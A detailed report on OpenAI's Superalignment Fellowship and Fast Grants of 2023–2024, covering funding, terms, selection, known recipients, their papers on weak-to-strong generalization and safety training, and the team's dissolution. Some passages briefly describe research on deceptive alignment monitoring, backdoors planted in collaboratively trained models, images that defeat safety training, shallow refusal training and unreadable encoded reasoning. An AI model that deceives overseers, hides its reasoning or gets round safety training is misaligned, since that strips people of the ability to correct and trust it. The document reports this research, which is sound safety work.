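# OpenAI's Superalignment Fellowship for Graduate Students, 2023–2024

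## What OpenAI offered graduate students, and why

The OpenAI Superalignment Fellowship was a one-year, $150,000 award for graduate students researching AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Half of the award was a stipend, and the other half paid for computing and other research costs. OpenAI announced the fellowship on 14 December 2023 as one track of Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million programme it launched with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

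### The Superalignment team and its problem

The fellowship took its name from a research team that OpenAI set up in July 2023 and dissolved in May 2024. The team's subject was superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. In the founding post, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years. The goal was to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" within those four years. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike gave the target date as the middle of 2027.

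The team wanted to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then use large amounts of computing power to run it on the rest of the problem. This automated researcher would itself have to be aligned first, so the team needed a training method that works on tasks people find hard to judge, and ways to search the trained model for bad behaviour and for signs of problems in its internal workings. It also planned to train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to check that its methods would catch them.

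Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the main method that had already worked on ChatGPT, depends on people being able to tell good outputs from bad ones. People first rate a model's outputs. Developers use those ratings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what people will approve of. They then adjust the original model so that its outputs score well with the reward model. If people cannot tell good outputs from bad ones, their ratings contain no information about the difference, and the later steps cannot recover it.

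OpenAI's grant announcement, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, gave the example of a superhuman model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human reviewers could not reliably tell whether the code was safe to run. Collin Burns (2023), a member of the team, added in his talk *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that reviewers would also not know whether the model had followed their instructions or whether its answers to their questions about the code were true.

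OpenAI stated this conclusion more confidently in July, when it wrote that current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence", than in December, when it wrote that they "may no longer be sufficient". The weaker wording seems to fit the argument better, which concerns people judging outputs without help.

[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "The weaker wording fits the argument better, since the argument concerns people who judge outputs without help."]

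OpenAI offered to fund research on AI tools that could make a million lines of code checkable, which might keep human feedback useful for longer. The company believed that superintelligence could arrive within ten years, but it gave no argument for that date in the announcement.

### The December 2023 programme

Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for ordinary Fast Grants of $100,000 to $2 million, while graduate students could apply for the fellowship, which was worth more than the smallest ordinary grant. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2023), another member of the team, took credit in a short post, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, for having "made this happen" and gave the deadline as 18 February 2024.

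OpenAI changed the plan shortly before the launch. In his talk, dated 9 December, Burns spoke of $7 million in grants and more than $2 million in prizes for the best work following up the team's first paper. According to a note on the transcript, OpenAI dropped the prizes and moved the money into the Fast Grants, which probably accounts for most of the increase from $7 million to $10 million.

That first paper was about weak-to-strong generalization, the direction OpenAI singled out in its post on the results, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023). The term covers what a strong model learns when trained on a weaker supervisor's labels, and whether it can surpass that supervisor. People would be the weak supervisors of a superhuman AI. No such AI was available to experiment on, so the team used a small model in place of the people and a large model in place of the AI.

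The researchers trained a small model, at about the level of GPT-2, a 2019 system, on a task with correct answers. On one typical language task, Burns reported, it got a little over 60% right. They then trained the much stronger GPT-4 on the small model's answers, including its mistakes. For comparison, they also trained GPT-4 on the correct answers. GPT-4 trained on the small model's answers did clearly better than the small model, but clearly worse than when it was trained on the correct answers. The team then changed the training to encourage GPT-4 to make confident predictions, even where it disagreed with the small model, and accuracy rose above 80%.

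This was encouraging, but the method did not work on ChatGPT preference data, the setting closest to RLHF. The analogy is also imperfect because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their errors, whereas GPT-4 had no particular practice at imitating GPT-2. A superhuman model might therefore copy its supervisors' mistakes more readily than GPT-4 did. OpenAI acknowledged both problems and presented them as work for the researchers it hoped to fund.

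Interpretability, the second direction, is the study of what goes on inside a model. OpenAI asked whether it could lead to an "AI lie detector". Such a tool would help in the code example, where a reviewer has to ask the model what its code does and cannot check the answer.

Scalable oversight means using AI systems to help people judge AI outputs that are too complex to judge unaided. For instance, one model might flag suspicious passages in another model's code so that a human reviewer only has to check those. The drawback is that the reviewer then has to trust the first model.

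OpenAI also listed honesty, chain-of-thought faithfulness, adversarial robustness, and "evals and testbeds" without explaining them. Chain-of-thought faithfulness concerns whether the reasoning a model writes down reflects how it reached its answer. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to make it fail. Evals are tests of models, and testbeds are settings for trying out alignment methods. Most of this list follows the team's own plan from July, so the grants look like an attempt to get outsiders working on the team's agenda, though OpenAI left the list open to other ideas.

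### Schmidt's share of the money

OpenAI did not say in the announcement how much of the $10 million came from Schmidt. It described the programme as a partnership and used the words "together with @ericschmidt" in its launch tweet, which Tom's Guide reproduced in *OpenAI is paying researchers to stop superintelligent AI from going rogue* (2023). Aschenbrenner thanked Schmidt "for the support".

The only specific claim about how the funding was split comes from a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, under a post by Yadav about the grants. The commenter wrote, without giving a source, that at least half of the funding came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, and that OpenAI was publicising and administering the programme.

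Tax filings lend the comment some support. OpenAI's nonprofit parent reported $5,023,159 in contributions for 2023, the year of the launch, up from $1,611 the year before (OpenAI, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, 2023). That is almost exactly half of $10 million, but the public copy withholds the donor's name, and the money could have been for something else. Contributions fell to $4,433 in 2024 (OpenAI, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, 2024), so any further money from Schmidt must have come by another route. It is plausible that Schmidt paid half, but this is an inference.

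Schmidt was already a philanthropic partner in a separate AI Safety Fund of over $10 million, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had announced in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates*. His organisation Schmidt Sciences later started its own safety research programme, with 27 projects in its first round and access to OpenAI's models.

### The terms of the fellowship

The fellowship paid a $75,000 stipend and another $75,000 for computing and research. OpenAI hoped to pay the computing money directly to students "rather than going through your university", so that they could decide how to use the computing without intermediaries. It did not guarantee this arrangement, but offered to work with each student's circumstances.

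Direct payment could also save money. A university that handles a grant usually keeps a share for indirect costs, such as buildings and administration. OpenAI capped these at 10% of a project's direct costs. If a university had received the $75,000 and charged the full 10%, about $6,800 would have gone to indirect costs, leaving about $68,200 for research.

It is unclear how often students received the money directly. In its 2024 return, the OpenAI nonprofit answered "No" when asked whether it had reported more than $5,000 in grants to individuals in the United States, and gave the same answer for individuals abroad. Given the February deadline, most first payments should have fallen in that year. Another part of OpenAI may have paid the fellows, or the money may have gone through universities.

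How much computing $75,000 would buy depends on the price of renting graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models. Researchers usually rent them by the hour, and prices vary by chip and provider, so the rates here are assumptions rather than quoted 2024 prices. At $2 an hour, $75,000 buys 37,500 GPU-hours, enough to run about four GPUs continuously for a year. At $4 an hour, it buys 18,750 GPU-hours, enough to run about two. That is far less than a leading AI company uses, but a student can do a good deal of work on smaller models with it. Burns similarly told his audience that weak-to-strong research did not need a huge amount of computing and was accessible to academics.

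OpenAI asked for little in return: a brief progress email every quarter and a write-up at the end, usually the paper or papers the grantee had written. It also expected grantees to publish their results or otherwise make them public. It planned to invite them to a group on Slack, a workplace messaging service, with other grantees, OpenAI researchers and alignment researchers from elsewhere. It also planned to arrange office hours with its own staff, but it did not promise any student a mentor.

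The award ran for one year "in the first instance". OpenAI hoped to continue the programme if it went well, but did not commit to a second year.

### Who could apply

Applicants needed no experience in alignment. OpenAI was "actively looking" for people who would be working on it for the first time, as it had been in July when hiring for the team. It thought alignment had become a machine learning problem, so someone good at machine learning could contribute quickly. Burns told his audience much the same, and added that expertise from neighbouring areas such as robustness could be very useful.

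The programme extended beyond the United States. OpenAI expected to fund people and institutions "in most other countries as well, barring legal restrictions", according to Grantable's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a third-party listing that appears to preserve OpenAI's wording. That listing covers only the ordinary grants, but at least one foreign university, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), took the fellowship to be open to its students and advertised both tracks in its *OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grants*. Whatever OpenAI hoped about payment, UTS required applications to go through its research grants office, with an internal deadline nine days before OpenAI's.

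Students who needed something different, such as more computing power, could apply for an ordinary grant "as well", but OpenAI did not say whether a student could hold both awards at once. OpenAI did not define "graduate student" in the announcement or in its FAQ entry on the fellowship, so it is unclear whether master's students qualified or only doctoral students. It also did not say in either text whether the stipend had to cover tuition, or what would happen to a fellow who graduated partway through the year.

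## How recipients were chosen, and who they were

OpenAI ran one application process for all of Fast Grants, so students applying for the fellowship had the same deadline, 18 February 2024, as laboratories asking for up to $2 million. It told applicants a fair amount about the procedure but very little about how it would choose between them.

### From application to payment

OpenAI told applicants that "concrete, clear, and concise wins the day" and that it expected a lot of applications. It asked for their background, what they planned to work on, and why the work mattered for aligning AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can). Longer material could go in links or attachments. One person could take part in several applications for different projects if they mentioned the others on the form.

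Applicants also sent a budget. For projects longer than a year, OpenAI asked for a separate budget for each year and a timeline of milestones, and in some cases it would pay in annual instalments after a light review of progress. Little of this would have applied to prospective fellows, because the fellowship paid a fixed sum for a single year.

OpenAI promised applicants an answer within four weeks of the deadline, by 17 March. Successful applicants would first receive preliminary approval. OpenAI would then ask them to confirm some details, carry out due diligence, give formal approval and have them sign a grant agreement. OpenAI did not explain what due diligence involved, but it presumably meant checking who the recipients were and whether the company could lawfully pay them. OpenAI aimed to finish these steps and transfer the money within a month of preliminary approval, which would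 have been by mid-April.

OpenAI may have kept roughly to this timetable. According to a *Research Highlight* article by the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, its assistant professor Zhiyuan Li and Sanjeev Arora of Princeton jointly received a Fast Grant in April 2024. That is later than 17 March, but it would fit if they had preliminary approval in March and final approval a few weeks later.

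OpenAI posted a template of its grant agreement and told applicants that applying did not commit them to its terms. It expected to use different terms for universities, where its funding would generally count as a gift. Universities usually distinguish gifts from sponsored research, which funds a specified project under a contract that may set out what the researchers must deliver and who owns any inventions. A gift supports a broader purpose and normally gives the donor no rights over the results, so it takes less negotiation. That would have helped OpenAI, which wanted to pay within a month.

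OpenAI did not explain why it preferred to make a gift, but a gift suited a funder that asked for little in return. OpenAI still wanted quarterly updates and a final write-up, however, and some universities treat money with reporting duties as sponsored research rather than a gift.

The company capped indirect costs at 10% for colleges and universities, and applicants had to confirm with their institution that it would accept the cap. Many American research universities charge the federal government much more, adding 50% or more to a project's direct costs. On a $200,000 grant, a 10% rate leaves about $182,000 for the research, while a 50% rate leaves about $133,000.

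### Fifty awards from 2,700 applicants

OpenAI does not appear to have published a list of recipients, the names of its reviewers, a scoring system, or how it divided the $10 million between fellowships and ordinary grants. It credited 18 people as contributors to the announcement, including Aschenbrenner, Burns, Leike and Sutskever, but did not say which of them, if any, would read applications.

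The only available figure for selectivity comes from the recipients' side. Andrew Lee, who finished a PhD at the University of Michigan in 2024, lists an "OpenAI Superalignment Grant" in a CV and notes that it went to 50 out of 2,700 applicants. TTIC gives the same numbers for Li and Arora's grant. Both probably got the numbers from OpenAI, perhaps in a message to recipients, so their agreement is weak confirmation. OpenAI does not seem to have published them.

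If the numbers are right, about 1.9% of applicants succeeded. Unless OpenAI started reviewing before the deadline, it would have had to review nearly 100 applicants a day to answer everyone within the following four weeks, which helps explain the advice to be brief.

The Alignment Project, a later programme run by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), was less selective than Fast Grants and more open about its results. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the project, which received more than 800 applications in its first funding round. UK AISI shortlisted 101 proposals for full applications and announced 60 grantees, so at most 7.5% of the original applications succeeded. OpenAI described no shortlist or second application for Fast Grants, so its reviewers apparently had to decide on the first submission alone.

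If OpenAI spent the whole $10 million and the 50 awards include both tracks, the average award was $200,000, near the bottom of the range for ordinary grants. This average isn't enough to work out how many recipients were fellows, because ordinary grants could vary so much in size. The table shows what the average ordinary grant would have been for different numbers of fellows.

| Fellows, at $150,000 each | Ordinary grants | Money left for ordinary grants | Average ordinary grant |
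|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | $10 million | $200,000 |
| 10 | 40 | $8.5 million | $212,500 |
| 25 | 25 | $6.25 million | $250,000 |
| 40 | 10 | $4 million | $400,000 |
| 48 | 2 | $2.8 million | $1.4 million |

Every average in the last column is between $100,000 and $2 million, so by this arithmetic there could have been anywhere from 0 to 48 fellows. There could not have been 49, because the single remaining ordinary grant would have been $2.65 million, or 50, because the fellowships would have totaled only $7.5 million.

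The fellowship's success rate is just as uncertain, because nobody has published how many students applied. If a third of the 2,700 applicants wanted the fellowship, the rate would be 2.8% with 25 fellows or 1.1% with ten.

### The students OpenAI funded

Five graduate students have reported support from OpenAI that was, or may have been, a Superalignment award. Only Hunter Lang, a PhD student in David Sontag's clinical machine learning group at MIT, clearly held the fellowship. Lang identified the award as the Superalignment fellowship for graduate students, while the other four were less specific.

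Andrew Lee was probably a fellow too. Lee's CV lists the award under "Fellowships" but calls it a grant, and because the CV has no heading for grants, an ordinary grant might be listed there too. If the award was the fellowship, Lee was a Michigan student for only part of the fellowship year, because Lee moved to a postdoctoral post at Harvard in September 2024, about five months after the first payments were due.

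Rylan Schaeffer, a computer science PhD student in the Stanford Trustworthy AI Research group, had a Superalignment award of some kind. A co-author with the initials "RS" thanks OpenAI for a "Superalignment grant" in the acknowledgements of *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey by Anka Reuel, Ben Bucknall and colleagues. Schaeffer lists the survey among his papers in *Publications*, so the initials are almost certainly his. The wording could refer to either track.

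A student who received an award was not necessarily a fellow. Ashwinee Panda received a Fast Grant while doing a PhD at Princeton, but gives the amount as $200,000, which is $50,000 more than the fellowship paid, and reports holding it as principal investigator, the person in charge of a funded project. This was almost certainly an ordinary grant, which students could also apply for. Schaeffer and Andrew Lee could also have held ordinary grants.

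The evidence for Yoonho Lee, a Stanford PhD student advised by Chelsea Finn, is much weaker. Lee credits OpenAI and another funder, KFAS, with supporting the research, but does not name an award. The credit is in the present tense on a page that also lists work from 2026, and a one-year award from spring 2024 should have ended by then. The credit could be left over from the fellowship or could refer to different OpenAI money, so it is not enough to count Lee as a Superalignment recipient.

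Including Li and Arora's joint grant, these cases account for at most six of the 50 awards, and they are unlikely to be representative. Researchers who stay in academia tend to keep public CVs and thank their funders in papers, while a student who left for a company after the fellowship has less reason to mention it.

### Newcomers and people already in the field

Of the four students with a documented Superalignment award, Lang comes closest to the newcomers OpenAI was looking for. The other three had published on alignment or a closely related topic before OpenAI announced the programme.

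Lang worked on self-supervised learning, which uses data that people have not labelled, and on weak supervision, which uses labels that are cheap to produce but often wrong. The intended uses were mostly medical. Before the PhD, Lang had studied optimisation methods at Microsoft Research and, as a master's student, ways of approximating calculations in statistical models. None of this was alignment research in OpenAI's sense, but Lang's work with unreliable labels was good preparation for studying weak-to-strong generalization. Lang spent the summer of 2024 as an intern at FAIR, Meta's AI research lab.

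Among the professors, Li looks like a similar case. According to TTIC, Li's main interest was the theory of deep learning, including the "implicit bias" of optimisation algorithms. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to arrive at some solutions rather than others when many fit the training data equally well. It matters for weak-to-strong generalization because it could determine whether the strong model copies its supervisor's errors or learns the task itself. Li and Arora planned to look for a theory of when the strong model learns the task, and to design training algorithms that make this more likely.

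Andrew Lee worked as a software engineer at Ford and then at Clinc, where Lee researched dialogue systems, before starting the PhD in 2020. Lee's early papers at Michigan were about mental health and systems that try to recognise empathy in text. By 2023 Lee had written an interpretability paper with Neel Nanda and Martin Wattenberg, so Lee had begun moving into the field before the award. Lee joined Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas at Harvard, and was later a program chair of interpretability workshops in 2025 and 2026.

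Schaeffer's background was partly in neuroscience. Several of his papers concern grid cells, brain cells that help animals keep track of where they are, and whether artificial neural networks explain them. He had also co-written a workshop paper on monitoring for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system appears to share its developers' goals but does not. He and his co-authors presented it in July 2023, the month OpenAI founded the Superalignment team. He remained a Stanford PhD student after the award, and his name appears on the technical report for Gemini 2.5, a Google model from 2025.

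Panda had spent most of the PhD on security and privacy, including how an attacker could plant a lasting backdoor in a model that many parties train together. This work was close to adversarial robustness, one of the topics OpenAI had said it wanted to fund. Panda was already giving talks on the alignment of large language models in September 2023, three months before the programme began, and had co-written a paper on images that can defeat a model's safety training. Panda was therefore not a newcomer in OpenAI's sense, although Panda's expertise still came largely from a neighbouring field.

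Panda then became a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Maryland, and in 2025 took a staff research post at the company Together AI. That year Panda also won three grants for similar work, worth $838,000 in total, from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. One was to study reasoning that a model encodes in a form people cannot read.

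## What the recipients published

A paper counts here as the fellowship's output only if one of its authors credits the award, in the acknowledgements or elsewhere. Other papers count only as work by a recipient. OpenAI aimed to pay its first grantees by mid-April 2024, so the award cannot have paid for research that was already public by then.

Two papers meet this criterion. In one, *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan acknowledge partial support from an OpenAI "Superalignment Fast" grant. Hunter Lang has described the award as the graduate fellowship, so it is almost certainly the same money. The paper came out in May 2024, about a month after the first payments were due, so Lang had probably done most of the work before any money arrived.

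The other is *Feedback Descent* (2025), in which Yoonho Lee, Boen and Finn thank the "OpenAI Superalignment Fellowship". This is much better evidence than Lee's web page, which mentions OpenAI but no award, and Lee was very probably a fellow. The paper dates from November 2025, about seven months after a one-year award from April 2024 should have ended, but research often appears well after its funding ends.

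Rylan Schaeffer's governance survey is a possible third, but the "Superalignment grant" in its acknowledgements may have been an ordinary one.

### The experiment Lang's theory addresses

Lang's paper is a step towards explaining the weak-to-strong results of December 2023. OpenAI scored them with a measure called performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

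Here "teacher" is the small model's accuracy, "student" is the large model's accuracy when trained on the small model's labels, and "ceiling" is the large model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If the teacher is 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the large model has recovered half the gap between teacher and ceiling.

The team tried 22 language datasets, a set of chess puzzles and the ChatGPT preference data. On the language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median was about 25%, but training the student to be confident in its own predictions raised it to nearly 80%. On chess, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest teachers, but sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. On the preference data, students usually recovered about 10%.

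Training rewards a student for reproducing its teacher's labels, including the mistakes, so it is not obvious why the student should outperform the teacher. OpenAI pointed out that with unlimited data, the student should become a perfect copy of its teacher. In practice, larger students repeated their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller students did, though they still repeated some. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires the correct labels.

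OpenAI also warned that its models had learned from text written by people who could already do these tasks. That may have made the right answers easier to draw out than superhuman knowledge would be.

### Correcting the teacher's mistakes

Lang and colleagues distinguished two effects. In "pseudolabel correction", the student is more accurate than its teacher on the examples the teacher labelled. In "coverage expansion", the student also does well on examples the teacher left unlabelled.

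Their running example is sorting film reviews into positive and negative. The teacher is a crude rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label. The rule mislabels a review that calls watching the film "an incredible burden". Changing the phrase to "a horrible burden" barely alters the meaning, but the rule then labels the review correctly. A student that treats the two versions alike cannot copy the mistake on the first without also getting the second wrong.

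This only helps if enough of the teacher's mistakes have correctly labelled relatives, and the expansion condition makes that precise. Call two reviews neighbours if one is a paraphrase of the other, and consider only the negative reviews that the teacher labelled. Take a group of reviews that the teacher got right, and find all their neighbours among the reviews it got wrong. The condition holds with constant c if, for every relevant group,

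(share of the teacher's mistakes that are neighbours of the group) > c × (group's share of the teacher's correct labels)

With c = 0.8, if a relevant group contains 90% of the correctly labelled reviews, its neighbours must include more than 72% of the mistakes. A group is relevant if it makes up more than a minimum share, q, of the correctly labelled reviews and some possible student would get exactly those reviews right while giving each the same label as its neighbours.

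Lang and colleagues then proved a limit on the student's true error rate, E, within the class:

E ≤ d + a(1 − 1.5c) + 2ar / (1 − 2a)

- a is the teacher's error rate, which must be between zero and one half.
- d is the share of reviews on which the student disagrees with the teacher.
- c is the expansion constant.
- r is the share of reviews to which the student gives a different label from at least one neighbour.

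The theorem also requires q to be below 0.75(1 − 2a). The share of reviews on which the student disagrees with the teacher or differs from a neighbour can be at most (1 − a + 3ac)/4.

The first two terms come from counting the student's mistakes. Suppose there are two possible labels and the student corrects a share b of the teacher's mistakes. Those corrections make up ab of its disagreements with the teacher, so the remaining d − ab are new mistakes. The student also copies a(1 − b) of the teacher's mistakes, which brings its total error rate to d + a(1 − 2b). Expansion makes b large because the student's correct labels carry over to neighbouring reviews that the teacher got wrong. The formula above uses 0.75c as a cautious estimate of b, and its last term allows for reviews where labels do not carry over.

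In an example with 1,000 negative reviews, the teacher gets 200 wrong, so a = 0.2. The student disagrees with the teacher on 180, so d = 0.18, and it labels all paraphrases consistently, so r = 0. If c = 0.8, the limit is 0.18 + 0.2(1 − 1.2) = 0.14, so the student makes at most 140 mistakes, at least 60 fewer than the teacher.

A tighter version of the theorem lowers this to 70. In that worst case, the student corrects 155 of the teacher's mistakes, copies the other 45 and adds 25 of its own. If c were only 0.3, the simpler limit would be 290 mistakes, too high to show that the student had improved on its teacher.

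A second theorem covers the unlabelled reviews, which must have enough neighbours among both the reviews the teacher labelled correctly and those it mislabelled. Lang and colleagues also proved versions of both theorems for students that give most reviews the same label as most of their neighbours. This assumption is more realistic, since small changes to an input can often flip a real model's answer.

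### The test on film reviews

The researchers tried the keyword rule on IMDb, a standard set of 50,000 film reviews, and it labelled only 6% of them. They trained two simple student models on those labels. One used only information about which words a review contained. The other used SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into numbers reflecting its meaning. The table gives their accuracy on the test reviews.

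| Reviews | Keyword teacher | Word-based student | SentenceBERT student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, labelled by teacher | 89.5% | 89.5% | 95.5% |
| Positive, labelled by teacher | 67.1% | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| Negative, unlabelled | no label | 100% | 85.8% |
| Positive, unlabelled | no label | 0% | 74.9% |
| All reviews | not applicable | 50.1% | 81.8% |

The word-based student matched the teacher's accuracy and classified every other review as negative. The SentenceBERT student got 81.8% overall, compared with 89.4% when trained on correct labels. It clearly corrected the teacher on negative reviews. On positive reviews the gain was two points, well within the variation between training runs.

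The theory's error limits reflected this difference. For negative reviews, the researchers measured c at about 0.85, and the tighter formula gave an error limit of 5%, compared with the teacher's error rate of 11%. The worst of five trained students had an error rate of 4%. For positive reviews, c was about 0.5 and the limit was 37%, above the teacher's error rate of 33%. The worst student also did worse than the teacher, with an error rate of 35%.

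The error bounds were looser on the unlabelled reviews, at 37% for negative and 33% for positive, while the worst students had error rates of 16% and 29%. These bounds still improved on an earlier one the researchers examined, which counts every unlabelled example as an error and is therefore almost useless when the teacher skips 94% of the examples.

These numbers are not guarantees, however. The researchers calculated the limits without the r term, which would have raised them. They also estimated c from five trained students, so another student might have a lower value. They used a paraphrasing model and GPT-4 to find neighbours. To check that each paraphrase kept its meaning, they used a classifier trained on the correct labels, which nobody would have for the work of a superhuman AI.

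The test was also small, using one dataset and a keyword rule as the teacher rather than a weaker language model. It ran on a single machine with four GPUs, so the fellowship's computing money could easily have covered it. The paper contains no new training method, only a suggestion to look for student models that fit the weak labels while treating neighbouring examples consistently.

The expansion condition is probably the bigger problem for superalignment. Changing one word can be enough to fix a keyword rule's mistakes, but a person who misunderstands what a piece of code does would probably misjudge every rewritten version of it too. The person's mistakes would have few correctly labelled neighbours, so the theorem would offer little reason to expect the student to correct them.

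### Later theory

Later work by other researchers includes *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), which gives upper and lower bounds on the strong model's errors and on its calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches its accuracy. The paper concludes that the teacher must be accurate and well calibrated, and that too much training makes the strong model overfit to the teacher's labels. OpenAI had also seen this overfitting.

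They also proved that in regression, where models predict quantities rather than categories, the student can beat its teacher by at least the amount the two disagree. In Lang's bound, by contrast, more disagreement means a weaker guarantee. The results differ because the regression proof assumes conditions under which disagreement is a sign of improvement, whereas Lang's bound also covers a student that disagrees with its teacher and is wrong.

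*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a paper on choosing weak supervisors, cites several more theoretical papers from 2025. In one, Zhiyuan Li, Sanjeev Arora and their colleagues proved that weak-to-strong generalization occurs even in random feature networks, very simple networks where training adjusts only the last layer. Li and Arora had planned to study something close to this with an ordinary grant they shared from OpenAI. The paper may well be a product of that grant, but a matching topic is not enough to count it as one.

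### Yoonho Lee's work on feedback

*Feedback Descent* describes a way to get more information from each judgement of a model's output. Lee and colleagues had a judge pick the better of two outputs and explain the choice in words, whereas ordinary preference training uses only the choice. A language model, which was never retrained, then used all the explanations so far to revise the best version. The revision replaced that version if the judge preferred it.

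The researchers used the method to design drug-like molecules for six protein targets, and a computer simulation scored how well each molecule should bind. Its molecules averaged 9.91, compared with 9.46 for the best specialised method they tested. The average fell to 8.17 when the judge gave only its preference, without an explanation. The researchers also compared the method with GEPA, a leading method for writing language model prompts, on eight prompt-writing tests, and each method did better on four.

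The molecule scores are predictions, and nobody had tested the molecules in a laboratory. The method also needs a reliable judge, as its authors acknowledge. It suits problems where judging an answer is easier than producing one, but the Superalignment team worried most about answers that people cannot judge. So although the paper is fellowship output, it is only loosely connected to the problem the fellowship was meant to address.

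An earlier paper by Yoonho Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, is closer to RLHF. They thank OpenAI without naming an award, so by the rule the paper counts only as work by a recipient, though the fellowship is the most likely source of the support. To adapt a reward model to the preferences of particular users, they gave one model 100 output "heads", each a slightly different interpretation of the same training data, then used a few examples of a user's choices to set each head's weight.

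On RewardBench, a test of reward models, a small model scored 88.4% without this method. With it, the model scored 86.5% when given one example for each type of task, 88.5% with five, and 89.7% with ten. A larger model improved from 94.0% to 95.0% with ten. On four datasets where the inputs had changed but people's preferences had not, the method did no better than weighting all the heads equally.

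### Andrew Lee's work on toxicity

The fellowship could not have funded Andrew Lee's best-known alignment paper from this period, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), because the paper was public in January 2024, before applications closed. It is easy to mistake for fellowship work because Lee and colleagues presented it that summer at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, where it was among the 1.5% of submissions chosen for a talk.

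The paper examines what changes inside a language model when direct preference optimization (DPO) makes it less toxic. DPO trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. The researchers found that GPT-2 medium, a small and old model, kept the ability to produce toxic text after training but learned to bypass it. The result covers only one kind of behaviour in one small model, but it suggests that good behaviour after training is weak evidence that a harmful ability is gone.

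Lee later co-wrote a follow-up, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), which examines the same change neuron by neuron. In 2025, Lee and three co-authors won an Outstanding Paper Award at the Conference on Language Modeling for a paper on similarities in how different language models represent words. Four of the 418 accepted papers received the award. Lee's CV does not connect any of these papers to OpenAI's money, so it does not establish that the fellowship funded them.

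### Panda's work on shallow safety training

Ashwinee Panda's ordinary grant has a clearer link to a paper. Panda reports receiving it "for our work showing that current safety alignment is shallow". Xiangyu Qi, Panda and colleagues released that work, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, in June 2024. This was only about two months after the first payments were due, so OpenAI may have been funding a project already well under way.

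The researchers found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model produces one at a time. A model learns to begin with a refusal, and the rest of the answer follows from that beginning. The training does much less to make the later part of an answer safe independently of how it begins, so a model that reliably refuses in ordinary tests can still be fragile. The team also proposed ways to make the training affect more of the answer. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR 2025, another leading machine learning conference.

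## What happened to the programme after the Superalignment team was dissolved

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, about a month after it was due to pay the first grantees. Some recipients credited its support months or years later, but there is no sign that the company ran a second round.

### The team's last months

The team had been losing people for some time. Fortune (2024) reported in May that William Saunders had left earlier in the year. In April, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had taken credit for making the grants happen, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also spent time on the team. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had accused both of leaking information, though it was not clear what information.

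Aschenbrenner later gave a different account in a podcast interview, summarised in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. He said OpenAI had told him he was fired for taking security concerns to its board. OpenAI also objected to a document he had shared, but he denied that it contained anything sensitive.

Metz (2024) reported in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that Ilya Sutskever's departure became public on 14 May. Jan Leike posted "I resigned" the same day. Sutskever had stopped leading the team months earlier. In November 2023 he had voted with other board members to fire Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who soon returned. Sutskever did not come back to work after that and had no role in directing the team, according to Kahn (2024) in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. So Leike was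 already leading the team alone when OpenAI announced the grants that December and credited Sutskever as a contributor.

Leike explained his resignation on 17 May. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities" until they "reached a breaking point". He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. News of the dissolution came out the same day. OpenAI moved the team's remaining members, about 25 people, to other parts of the company.

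Six anonymous sources told Kahn that the team never got close to the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised it. Managers routinely refused its requests for extra GPUs. According to one source, OpenAI never told the team whether the promise meant 20% every year for four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it in the last year. Five sources said the shortage got worse after the attempt to fire Altman, while another said it had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The shortage should not have affected the fellows directly, because OpenAI had offered them money for computing rather than time on its own GPUs.

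OpenAI said its research teams would take over the work and that this change had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Altman replied to Leike, agreeing that the company had "a lot more to do". In a longer post the next day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns.

AI companies that have broken up safety teams argue that safety work belongs throughout the company. Critics answer that a dedicated team is more likely to get resources and a say in decisions. The Superalignment team does not fit the critics' argument well, because it was a dedicated team and still did not get the computing power it had been promised.

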